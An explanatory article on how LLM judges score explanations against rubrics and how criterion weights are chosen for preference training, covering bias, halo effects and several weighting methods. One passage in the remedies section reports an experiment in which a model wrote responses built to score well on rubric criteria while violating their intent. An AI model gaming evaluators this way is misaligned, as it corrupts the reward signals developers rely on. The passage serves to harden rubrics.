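A strict judge, by contrast, does no harm if it is equally strict with both explanations, because subtracting the same amount from each score leaves the difference unchanged. Switching judges between the two explanations can change that difference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays and compared several models with their successors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a 1,000-point scale. If a developer scored one explanation before such an update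 and the other after it, the preference label would mostly reflect the update.

The layout of the rubric also affects the scores. When a rubric lists what each score means, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and some judges favour certain positions in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on four datasets for this bias in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They rotated the five options so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

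When a prompt asked for several criteria at once, changing their order shifted the scores. Xu and colleagues also found that changing the order in the rubric changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts. Shifting every response's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, so position bias must affect some responses more than others, although some of the changes may only be ties that broke differently.

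### Overlapping criteria and the halo effect

Criteria can overlap because the qualities they measure go together. For example, cutting repetition usually makes a text both shorter and clearer. Scores can also move together because the judge's general impression affects every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since at least 1920. The two causes change the effective weights in the same way, but they need different remedies.

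Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measure how many independent directions a rubric really uses. They take the covariance matrix of the criterion scores and calculate its eigenvalues, which are the variances along directions that don't correlate with one another. If $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of their sum, then

$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

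The effective dimensionality is 4 for four uncorrelated criteria with equal spread and 1 for four perfect duplicates. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effective dimensionality is about 2.5. In the example with unequal spreads, it is about 1.4 out of 3, even though the criteria don't overlap. A low figure can therefore come from overlapping criteria or from unequal spreads, and a developer has to check the correlations and variances to find out which.

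Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from several sources on a set of general chatbot responses. They also measured how often a judge with each rubric agreed with the preference labels in four datasets:

| Rubric source | Criteria | Independent directions | Agreement with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 3 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 9 | 7 | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 10 | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 20 | 15 | 65.0% |
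| AutoRule | 25 | 18 | 68.2% |

Auto-Rubric predicted preferences slightly better than the other rubrics, even though half of its 20 criteria were redundant by this measure. AgentEval did almost as well with four criteria. Overlap changes what a weight means, but removing overlap doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, gives a reason to keep rubrics short, warning that each added criterion creates more ways for the scores to interfere with one another.

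Halo is harder to measure, because a good writer may deserve high scores on everything. Sunkavalli's judges scored five competencies in each of 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The average raw correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, so the 0.8 in the earlier example is at the high end of what real judges produce. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part that essay quality and judge severity could explain. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

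Human raters show the halo effect too. An initial comparison suggested that the models might have more halo than trained human raters, but the two groups had scored different essays on different categories. When Sunkavalli had the models score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the models showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people who scored it, and 0.37 on the second set, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for its human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question of who shows more halo as unresolved because the figures changed so much with the method of calculation.

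A more direct way to test whether a judge confuses criteria is to change one quality of a text and see which scores change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use part of this design. They make minimal edits, some that change the quality being evaluated and some that preserve it, and check whether the judge's verdict changes only when it should. All seven judges were more sensitive to edits along one of the two axes tested than along the other, but a single verdict can't show whether a change in one quality affected the score for another.

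Developers can run the fuller test on their own rubrics. In explanation C, for instance, they could replace the applicant's debts with the time in the job and leave the style alone. The faithfulness score should fall and the clarity score should stay at 4. If the clarity score also falls regularly over a few dozen edits like this, the judge is mixing up the two criteria.

### Human and model judges of the same explanations

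*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people as judges of explanations. A neural network classified irises into two species from four measurements, and the judges saw its explanations for six flowers. LIME explanations listed how much each measurement pushed the prediction towards one species or the other. Similarity-based explanations pointed to similar flowers in the training data. In a third condition, the judges saw no explanation but still had to give scores.

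The judges first predicted the species, then rated five statements from 1 to 5. The language models did both tasks in one prompt, and the researchers collected 38 responses from each model to match the number of people. The table shows where the models' average ratings differed significantly from people's.

| Criterion | GPT-4o differed from people on | Mistral differed from people on |
|---|---|---|
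| Understandability | No explanation | Nothing |
| Satisfaction | Similarity, no explanation | LIME |
| Completeness | Similarity, no explanation | LIME |
| Usefulness | Similarity, no explanation | LIME |
| Trustworthiness | Similarity, no explanation | LIME, no explanation |

The models and people agreed most closely on understandability. On the other four criteria, whether a model matched people depended much more on the type of explanation than on the criterion. GPT-4o matched them on LIME explanations, and Mistral matched them on similarity explanations. This pattern would appear if the ratings reflected a general impression of each type. It would also appear if the four statements being rated meant much the same thing, which is plausible because they all concern whether the explanation supports the reader's decision.

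For preference pairs, the comparison between LIME and similarity matters most. People's ratings of the two types didn't differ significantly on any of the five criteria. GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly on all five, and Mistral's on all but understandability. A pair with one explanation of each type would therefore get a confident label from GPT-4o for a difference that people hardly noticed. Some of this contrast arises because 38 responses from one model vary much less than responses from 38 people, so even a small difference becomes statistically significant.

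GPT-4o also rated an explanation as more useful than none, but its accuracy at naming the species didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. So its usefulness score didn't measure whether the explanation had helped it name the species.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace people as judges of explanations. Their evidence comes from an easy task and two models that have since been overtaken by newer ones. Because all the explanations supported the correct species, the study can't show how either judge would treat a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The study is more useful for deciding what developers should check than for predicting how current judges would perform.

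### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce halo is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge doesn't see its other scores. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default for the same reason. Scoring separately also removes any effect of the order of the criteria. However, a rubric with four criteria then needs four calls per explanation. The judge also still reads the whole text each time, so a fluent style can influence its faithfulness score.

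When scores bunch together, the rubric needs anchored levels, which describe what an explanation must do to earn each score. For faithfulness, a 5 might require the main cause to come first with no false causes, a 3 might mean that the main cause appears but another gets more emphasis, and a 1 might mean that the main cause is missing. Explanation B would then get its 3 for a stated reason. Anchors work best when the judge has something to check the text against. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examined how much judges follow a rubric's meaning and how much they react to the direction of its number scale. On news summaries, six of the seven judges (all but GPT-5.4) had the least trouble with consistency, which they could check against the article, and the most with coherence or relevance.

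Listing detailed levels can introduce position bias, and their specific wording is easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses that would score well on a criterion while violating its intention. The model succeeded 46.4% of the time against their own detailed criteria and 33.0% against AgentEval's simpler ones. Revising the detailed criteria, for example by adding conditions that cap the score, lowered the rate to 36.0% with little loss of agreement between judges.

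Repeated scoring reduces random variation. The most consistent judges in the study by Girrbach and colleagues gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and others managed 40% to 50%. Sunkavalli, on the other hand, found that one or two readings were enough for a stable score. The two results can both be right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability depends on the variety of the samples as well as on the judge:

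$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

Sunkavalli deliberately included weak and strong essays, which are easy to tell apart. Several explanations of one case by the same model are usually much closer in quality, so the same amount of error is more likely to rank them in the wrong order. Developers should therefore measure reliability on the kind of pairs they plan to build.

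Changing the order of the options between readings helps. For the judges that benefited in Xu and colleagues' tests, three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did, and five gave about 85%. But averaging can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If it always mistakes a plausible reason for the real one, ten readings will only make the wrong score more stable. Scoring four criteria in separate calls, with three readings of each, takes 12 calls per explanation.

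One call can provide a finer score if the judge's token probabilities are available. If the judge gives an explanation a probability of 0.6 for a score of 4 and 0.4 for a score of 5, the expected score is 4.4. For another explanation, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 4.1. If the judge reports only its most likely score, both explanations get 4. Girrbach and colleagues found that expected scores usually matched or beat ordinary ones, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy on pairs. One specialised judge, Prometheus, failed because it didn't follow the new prompt.

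If criteria still overlap after separate scoring, the developer can merge them. In the earlier example, averaging completeness, clarity and conciseness, then giving that average and faithfulness half the weight each, raises the effective weight of faithfulness from 11% to about 54%. However, the total then no longer treats the three as separate qualities. Roy and colleagues merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Their rule would keep clarity and conciseness separate, since a short text can be full of jargon. A developer who wants to keep them separate can lower their weights instead.

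Standardising corrects for unequal spread but not for overlap between criteria. The developer subtracts a criterion's average from each score and divides by the criterion's standard deviation, so that every criterion has a standard deviation of 1. In Colorado's high schools, this brought the effective weights to 30.3%, 40.7% and 29.0%, very close to the intended 30%, 40% and 30%. But the four criteria that correlated at 0.8 or not at all already had equal spreads, so standardising them would leave the effective weight of faithfulness at 11%. Standardised scores are also harder to explain, because some are negative, and they change whenever the pool of explanations changes.

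The most serious risk of standardising is that it can amplify noise in a criterion that barely varies. Suppose that all 100 explanations in a pool deserve 5 for faithfulness, but the judge mistakenly gives four of them a 4. The standard deviation is about 0.2, so dividing by it turns each one-point error into a loss of about 5 units. If clarity has a standard deviation of 1, going from 1 to 5 on clarity adds only 4 units, so a random error on faithfulness would outweigh the largest possible difference in clarity.

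An effective weight calculated from the scores alone wouldn't show this, because it counts noise as variation. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, separates true differences from noise for an example exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four longer ones. The longer questions made up 40% of the score range and about 42% of the variance in students' true scores, but 68% of the error variance. A developer can do a rough version of this check on a judge by comparing scores from repeated readings. If a criterion's scores for one explanation vary between readings about as much as its scores for different explanations do, the criterion adds little information, and the developer should improve its levels or leave its spread as it is.

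## Choosing one set of weights for all readers

Better scores still leave the developer to decide how much each criterion should count. Equal weights are one answer, and researchers have tried at least five others:

| Weights | What sets them | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The number of criteria | Nothing |
| Directly assigned | A model's rating of each criterion's importance | A call or two per prompt |
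| From pairwise comparisons | A model's choices between two criteria at a time | Two calls for every pair of criteria |
| Discounted for overlap | How strongly the criteria's scores correlate | Scores for many responses, without labels |
| Discounted for uncertainty | How often a verdict changes when the judge prompt is reworded | Several readings and some labelled verdicts |
| Fitted | People's choices between responses | Labelled pairs |

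All six use the same weights for every reader, although people may disagree about what matters in an explanation. Most of the six let the weights vary by prompt or task.

### Asking a model which criteria matter

The easiest alternative to equal weights is to show a model the whole rubric and ask it to weight each criterion. Yang, Pan and colleagues tested this in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), using six benchmarks of response pairs with known preferences. A judge decided whether each response met each criterion, and every method used the same verdicts, so only the weights differed. The model's weights beat equal weights by less than a percentage point on four benchmarks and did worse on the other two.

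Yang and colleagues think that a model can't reliably weigh a whole rubric at once, so their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), compares two criteria at a time. A model is given the user's prompt, the full rubric and two highlighted criteria, and it picks the one that should carry more weight or answers "neutral". It isn't given the responses, so it can't choose weights to suit one of them.

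To guard against position bias, ICW asks about every pair in both orders and treats one criterion as more important only if the two answers agree. The results go into a comparison matrix $M$, which has one row and one column per criterion:

$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if criterion } i \text{ wins in both orders} \\ 1/\alpha & \text{if criterion } j \text{ wins in both orders} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

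The developer sets the ratio $\alpha$ to a fixed number above 1, so the model only has to judge which criterion matters more, not how much more.

Take faithfulness, clarity and conciseness from the loan example. (Explanations A and B have the same completeness score, so its weight can't affect which of them wins.) Suppose the model ranks faithfulness above clarity and conciseness, and clarity above conciseness. If $\alpha$ is 2, the matrix is

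$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the criteria in that order. ICW takes its weights from the principal eigenvector of this matrix, which is the list of weights $w$ that satisfies

$$Mw = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In other words, multiplying the weights by the matrix changes their size but not their proportions. One way to find them is to start with equal weights, multiply by $M$, rescale the result to add up to 1, and repeat:

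| Step | Faithfulness | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one multiplication | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.190 |
| After two | 0.496 | 0.310 | 0.194 |
| Final weights | 0.493 | 0.311 | 0.196 |

These weights can't reproduce all three comparisons exactly. If faithfulness counts twice as much as clarity, and clarity twice as much as conciseness, then faithfulness should count four times as much as conciseness, but the matrix has a 2 there. ICW measures the mismatch with the consistency ratio:

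$$\text{CR} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{(K - 1) \times \text{RI}_K}$$

$K$ is the number of criteria, and $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $K$ only when the comparisons are perfectly consistent with each other. $\text{RI}_K$ is the average of $(\lambda_{\max} - K)/(K-1)$ for random matrices of the same size, usually 0.58 for three criteria. In the example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.054, so the ratio is $0.054/(2 \times 0.58)$, or about 0.05.

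This small mismatch is harmless, because it comes from using the same ratio for every comparison. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights keep the right order when the model's choices form a consistent ranking. A real contradiction gives a much larger consistency ratio. If the model also put conciseness above faithfulness, the three choices would form a circle, the weights would all be equal, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be 3.5 and the consistency ratio would be about 0.43.

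When the ratio exceeds a threshold, ICW prompts the model about every pair again and includes its earlier answers and reasons. It keeps the new matrix only if the ratio falls. Yang and colleagues allowed one such round.

The final weights in the example give A a total of 3.99 and B a total of 4.01, so B still wins, even though the model ranked faithfulness first. With $\alpha$ at 3, the weight on faithfulness rises to 0.584 and A wins by 4.17 to 3.83. The winner changes at a ratio of about 2.06. Yang and colleagues found that ICW's average accuracy hardly changed for ratios of 2 or more, but the labels on individual pairs can still change, so a developer still has to decide how many points of clarity a point of faithfulness is worth.

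The wording of the comparison prompt can also affect the weights. ICW's prompt tells the model to rank requirements in the user's request above general quality, and to answer "neutral" if the request gives no reason to prefer either criterion. A request to explain a refusal in plain language mentions clarity but not faithfulness, so the model might put clarity first. A developer with a fixed rubric of four criteria can avoid this risk by making the six comparisons by hand.

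### What the comparisons gained

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 set the weights and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged the responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response received the higher total, with half credit for ties.

| Benchmark | Equal | Directly assigned | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
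| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.762 |

ICW beat equal weights on all six. The improvement of "up to 5.79%" that Yang and colleagues report is a relative gain. On Precise-IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. The average gain was about 2.6 points, so for every 100 pairs, ICW corrected two or three more labels than it made wrong.

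Yang and colleagues chose both the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. Equal weights have no such settings, so the comparison probably overstates ICW's advantage a little. Still, ICW beat the best competing method on average over four benchmarks at every ratio they tried from 2 upwards, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular ratio.

Most of the benefit came from asking about one pair at a time. When the model compared all the pairs in a single call, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. But separate calls take more compute, because a rubric with $K$ criteria needs $K(K-1)$ of them per round, or 12 for four criteria and 380 for 20. The weights don't depend on the responses, so the same set can be used for every candidate for the same prompt.

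The choice of judge affected accuracy far more than the choice of weights. With equal weights on JudgeBench, accuracy was 0.589 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.802 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. ICW raised accuracy by 1.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 points with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Across the judges, ICW did worse than equal weights only with GPT-4.1-mini on ResearchQA, where accuracy fell from 0.583 to 0.580.

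Yang and colleagues also used the weighted totals as rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained three small language models on real users' prompts, then compared the models' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.71 | 19.07 | 23.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.08 | 33.83 | 37.66 |
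| Qwen3-4B | 42.14 | 43.70 | 46.39 |

On five measures from three benchmarks, ICW had the best result in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on BiGGen Bench, where a method that averages several sets of directly assigned weights scored 64.95 and ICW scored 64.78. GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the trained models, so some of the gain may reflect that model's own preferences.

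These results may not apply to DPO, where new weights matter only if they change which response is chosen or which pairs the developer keeps.

### Discounting overlap

A different approach ignores importance and corrects for overlap between criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat each criterion as a vote on which of two responses is better. They assume that every vote is right more often than chance would allow. Under that assumption and some limits on the noise, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong response is at most

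$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ lists how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the votes' errors. The bound falls when more informative criteria get more weight, and rises when heavily weighted criteria tend to make the same mistakes.

The ideal weights depend on $\mu$, which a developer can't estimate without labelled pairs. Shen and colleagues therefore use only the correlations, which they can estimate from unlabelled responses. They set the weights in proportion to

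$$\Sigma^{-1/2} \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The operation is called whitening. It converts the scores into uncorrelated quantities with equal spread, and weights those equally.

In the earlier example, faithfulness is uncorrelated with three criteria that correlate at 0.8 with one another. Whitening leaves the weight of faithfulness at 1 and divides each of the other weights by $\sqrt{2.6}$. After rescaling, faithfulness has a weight of 0.35 and each of the others has 0.22. Every criterion then has an effective weight of exactly 25%, whereas faithfulness had 11% under equal weights.

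Whitening can correct the accidental loss of influence caused by overlap between criteria. But faithfulness gained weight because it was uncorrelated with the other criteria, and an uncorrelated score for British spelling would have gained just as much. B still scores higher than A under the new weights, by 4.08 to 3.92. The assumption behind the method is doubtful for pairs like this one, because the worse explanation scores higher on clarity whenever a wrong reason is easier to state than the right one.

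A weighting that labels pairs more accurately doesn't always train a better model. With GPT-4o as the judge on JudgeBench, Shen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.0% for equal weights, 72.4% for weights assigned by a model and 73.3% for whitened weights. But after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 81.3% on BiGGen Bench with equal weights, 80.6% with model-assigned weights and 82.8% with whitened weights. The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B.

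The largest improvement came from better criteria. GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without a rubric, and only 42.9% with a rubric it wrote from the prompt alone. With the refined rubric, the score reached 70.0% before any change to the weights. A developer with limited time should probably refine the rubric before adjusting the weights.

### Discounting doubtful verdicts

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to verdicts that the judge can't give consistently. The judge checks each criterion with six differently worded prompts, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. If five of the six answers are "pass", the average is 0.83, which is 0.17 away from full agreement.

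To turn that distance into a weight, Pan and colleagues use about 2,000 verdicts for which they know the correct answer. For each of these, they measure the distance between the judge's average and the correct answer. The weight of a new verdict is then

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of known verdicts with at least the same distance}}{1 + \text{number of known verdicts}}$$

before rescaling. A unanimous verdict always gets 1. If 400 of the 2,000 known verdicts are at least 0.17 from the correct answer, the five-to-one verdict gets about 0.2. The method comes with a guarantee: if the new verdict resembles the known ones, the probability that it is correct and still gets a weight of 0.2 or less is at most 20%.

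This weighting beat equal weights for all three judges on all five benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 13.4 percentage points. Majority voting explains only part of the gain. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy on Precise-IF was 0.625 with equal weights and one reading, 0.682 with equal weights and six readings, and 0.759 with the full method.

For explanations, the method could give more weight to the wrong criteria. Pan and colleagues observe that format checks are usually clear-cut, while content quality is harder to judge. A judge can count words with confidence but may be unsure which factor caused a refusal, so the method would give conciseness more weight and faithfulness less. If the judge is unsure about faithfulness, the developer needs better evidence about the model or a different pair.

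The weights also depend on the response, so the two explanations in a pair can be scored with different weights. Suppose an explanation passes two criteria on doubtful verdicts, each with a raw weight of 0.2, and clearly fails a third, with a raw weight of 1. Its total is $0.4/1.4$, about 0.29. Another explanation clearly passes the first criterion and fails the other two on doubtful verdicts, for a total of $1/1.4$, about 0.71. The second explanation scores higher even though the first dominates it, passing the same criterion and one more, which could not happen with any fixed set of positive weights.

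### A study that found no gain

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined the verdicts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, whitening lowered accuracy from the baseline's 73.2% to 72.2%. With Llama 3.1 405B, it raised accuracy from 73.0% to 73.3%. Grouping the criteria into a tree and adding up the scores branch by branch lowered accuracy for both judges. Qian and colleagues conclude that the choice of criteria matters more than the way of combining them.

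The baseline used unequal weights, though, proportional to importance ratings from 1 to 5 that a model had already given each criterion. The experiment therefore compared whitening with directly assigned weights, and did not test whether unequal weights beat equal ones.

The two studies agree on the comparison they share, between whitening and directly assigned weights. Yang and colleagues tested whitening on RubricBench, the source of Qian and colleagues' preference pairs, and its accuracy was 0.780, against 0.778 for directly assigned weights. Comparing criteria in pairs, which Qian and colleagues didn't try, gave a larger gain, to 0.795.

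Overlap between criteria may explain why Shen and colleagues saw a benefit from whitening on other benchmarks. Their method repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and ends with about 20 per prompt. Narrow criteria split from the same broad one are likely to overlap, so whitening has more to correct. A rubric with a few distinct criteria would have little overlap to correct.

### Fitting weights to people's choices

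A developer with enough labelled pairs can derive the weights from the labels. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *EcomWriteBench* for 69 online-shopping tasks, such as writing product descriptions and answering customers. Three models scored responses on up to 37 criteria per task. Retail workers then chose between the two responses in each pair, and the main analysis used the 18,780 pairs on which they were unanimous.

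For each pair, let $d$ list the differences in criterion scores, preferred response minus the other, with each difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs. The researchers looked for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \max(0,\ 1 - w^\top d)^2$$

with no weight below zero. A pair adds nothing to this sum once the preferred response leads by at least 1. Pairs with a smaller lead, or in the wrong order, add more the further they fall short.

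Liang and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the tasks, then adjusted it for each of 13 categories and again for each task. A penalty can keep each adjusted set close to the broader one, which helps when a category or task has few pairs.

In their main experiment, they fitted the weights on some of each task's prompts and tested them on the others. The results were:

| Weights | Agreement with people |
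|---|---|
| Equal | 82.5% |
| Fitted to all tasks | 85.2% |
| Fitted by category | 87.1% |
| Fitted by task | 89.0% |

The researchers used the same results they report to choose the strength of the penalties, so the figures for categories and tasks may be slightly high. The pattern also held on a larger set of pairs that included split votes, although agreement was lower throughout. Equal weights matched the majority on 72.7% of those pairs and task weights on 77.3%.

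A separate experiment tested tasks that had contributed no pairs to the fitting. Equal weights agreed with people on 82.6% of pairs, weights fitted to the other tasks on 84.6%, and weights fitted to other tasks in the same category on 84.8%. The last two figures don't differ significantly. A developer starting a new task could therefore use weights fitted to other tasks, expect a gain of about two percentage points over equal weights, and improve further once the new task has its own labels.

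The fitted weights also varied with the purpose of the text. Content and meeting the user's intent received the largest share for customer service, while structure and format received it for food-delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display. One set of weights for every kind of explanation would probably be a compromise too.

### The case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model adds up several predictors using weights that are not the best fit to any data. Equal weights are the simplest example. In problems such as predicting students' grades, models with equal weights often predicted new cases as well as models with fitted weights did, and better than experts' overall judgements.

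Part of the reason is that fitted weights pick up noise. When Liang and colleagues fitted each task separately using about 11 pairs per task, agreement with people was 78.5%, four points below equal weights. Agreement rose to 80.4% with 21 pairs, still below equal weights, and to 84.0% with 52. An average task had about 15 criteria, so the smaller samples provided roughly one pair per weight. Starting from weights fitted to all the tasks solved most of the problem, giving 84.0% agreement even with 11 pairs.

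The other part of the reason is that the exact weights often make little difference. If good responses tend to score well on everything, almost any positive weights will put them first. To see how far this depends on the correlations, compare equal weights on four criteria with weights of 0.4 for faithfulness and 0.2 for each of the others. If the criteria have equal spread and the scores follow a bell curve, the two sets of weights disagree this often about which of two explanations is better:

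| Correlations between criteria | Pairs with different labels |
|---|---|
| All criteria at 0.5 | 5% |
| None | 11% |
| Faithfulness at −0.5 with clarity and with conciseness, which correlate at 0.8 with each other | 15% |

Dawes's argument works well for the first row, where a developer could reasonably keep equal weights and spend the effort elsewhere. It is weakest for the last row, where completeness is uncorrelated with the other criteria and the effective weight of faithfulness under equal weights is exactly zero.

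Among the loan explanations, C dominates A, but A and B conflict. A beats B only if faithfulness has more weight than clarity and conciseness combined. When the other three weights are equal, faithfulness needs a weight above 0.4, the threshold given earlier. If all possible sets of weights were equally likely, A would win with 25% of them and B with 75%.

Dawes's approach also requires that a higher score on each predictor indicate a better outcome. Greater clarity indicates a better explanation when the explanation gives the right reason, but not when it is like B, and any positive weight on clarity raises the total score in both cases.

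### What people reward in explanations

The benchmarks that support these weighting methods test general responses, including chat, coding, scholarly answers and shopping texts. None of them tests whether an explanation gives the real cause of a model's output. Their results show that better weights can bring total scores closer to people's preferences, but not which weights produce faithful explanations.

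The closest evidence concerns rationales, which are explanations of how to reach an answer. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) took responses to mathematical and logical questions from two collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. Three language models scored the responses on 12 qualities, and the three lead researchers scored a sample. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict people's choices from the scores, and used SHAP values to rank the qualities by their influence on the predictions.

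Two collections and four sets of scores gave eight rankings. Correctness was in the top five of all eight, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and faithfulness in only one. Conciseness was in the top five of five rankings, but in two of those a higher conciseness score made a response less likely to win.

People may still care about faithfulness. Those who chose between the responses could not see the computation behind them, and neither could the judges that scored faithfulness. The definition of faithfulness also accepted support from "the provided evidence", so it overlapped with correctness, and some of its effect on people's choices may have been attributed to correctness. The MT-Bench part had only 80 questions, and the researchers did not measure how well their own ratings agreed.

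Still, weights fitted to choices like these would reward explanations for sounding right and give little credit for faithfulness. To fit a weight for faithfulness, a developer needs labels from people who have seen evidence about the model, such as the judge's record in the loan example.

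## Setting weights for particular users

An auditor and an applicant who both ask why the lender refused a loan probably want different things from the answer. Even Yang and colleagues' method, which sets new weights for each request, would use the same weights for both.

### What readers want from an explanation

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys on how the purpose of an explanation affects which criteria matter. In the first, 35 experts on explainable AI rated the importance of 12 criteria on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one application, such as assessing loans or diagnosing patients, and up to six uses of its explanations: improving the model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting how it behaves, learning about the subject, and auditing the model. In the second, 32 crowd workers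 with investing experience rated the same criteria for an investment tool, but skipped the questions about improving the model.

Four of the 12 criteria match those in the loan example, although Liao and colleagues call clarity "comprehensibility" and conciseness "compactness". The two groups together gave these average ratings for three of the uses:

| Use | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness |
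|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 4.28 | 3.60 | 2.84 |
| Supporting a decision | 4.22 | 3.34 | 4.07 | 3.09 |
| Assessing what the model can do | 4.10 | 3.45 | 4.24 | 3.58 |

The experts rated faithfulness highest of the 12 criteria for auditing, and completeness third. For assessing what a model can do, as a new user might want to do before relying on it, clarity tied for first and completeness came eleventh. The ratings varied significantly with the explanation's purpose but not with the application, so purpose seems to matter more than whether the subject is loans or medicine.

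Two criteria that judge rubrics often omit also ranked near the top for most uses: whether the explanation states its own limitations and whether it conveys the model's uncertainty. Personal weights can't help a reader who cares about a quality the judge never scores.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set weights for each use, but the ratings are too close together to use directly. Dividing the four auditing ratings by their sum gives weights of about 0.30, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.18. With those weights, explanation B scores 4.12 and A scores 3.88, even though faithfulness had the highest rating. Like ICW's comparisons, the ratings give the order of the criteria but not how much of a gain on one would make up for a loss on another.

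### An auditor and an applicant

Suppose that an auditor and a refused applicant have the following weights. The judge's scores for the three loan explanations stay the same.

| Reader | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.35 | 3.65 | 4.55 |
| Applicant | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

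The auditor's total for A is $0.55 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.10 \times 3 + 0.10 \times 3 = 4.35$. The survey supports the order of the auditor's weights. It provides less evidence about the applicant's, because Liao and colleagues left out people who want to contest a decision.

The auditor's preference pair has A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, and the applicant's pair reverses them. As before, A beats B only if faithfulness has more weight than clarity and conciseness combined. For the auditor, faithfulness has a weight of 0.55 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.20. For the applicant, the weights are 0.30 and 0.60.

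Explanation C removes most of the conflict. The auditor likes it best, and the applicant rates it equal to B and above A. Some disagreements between users arise only because the available explanations are poor, so a developer should try generating more before building a system of personal weights.

### Training one model on both readers' pairs

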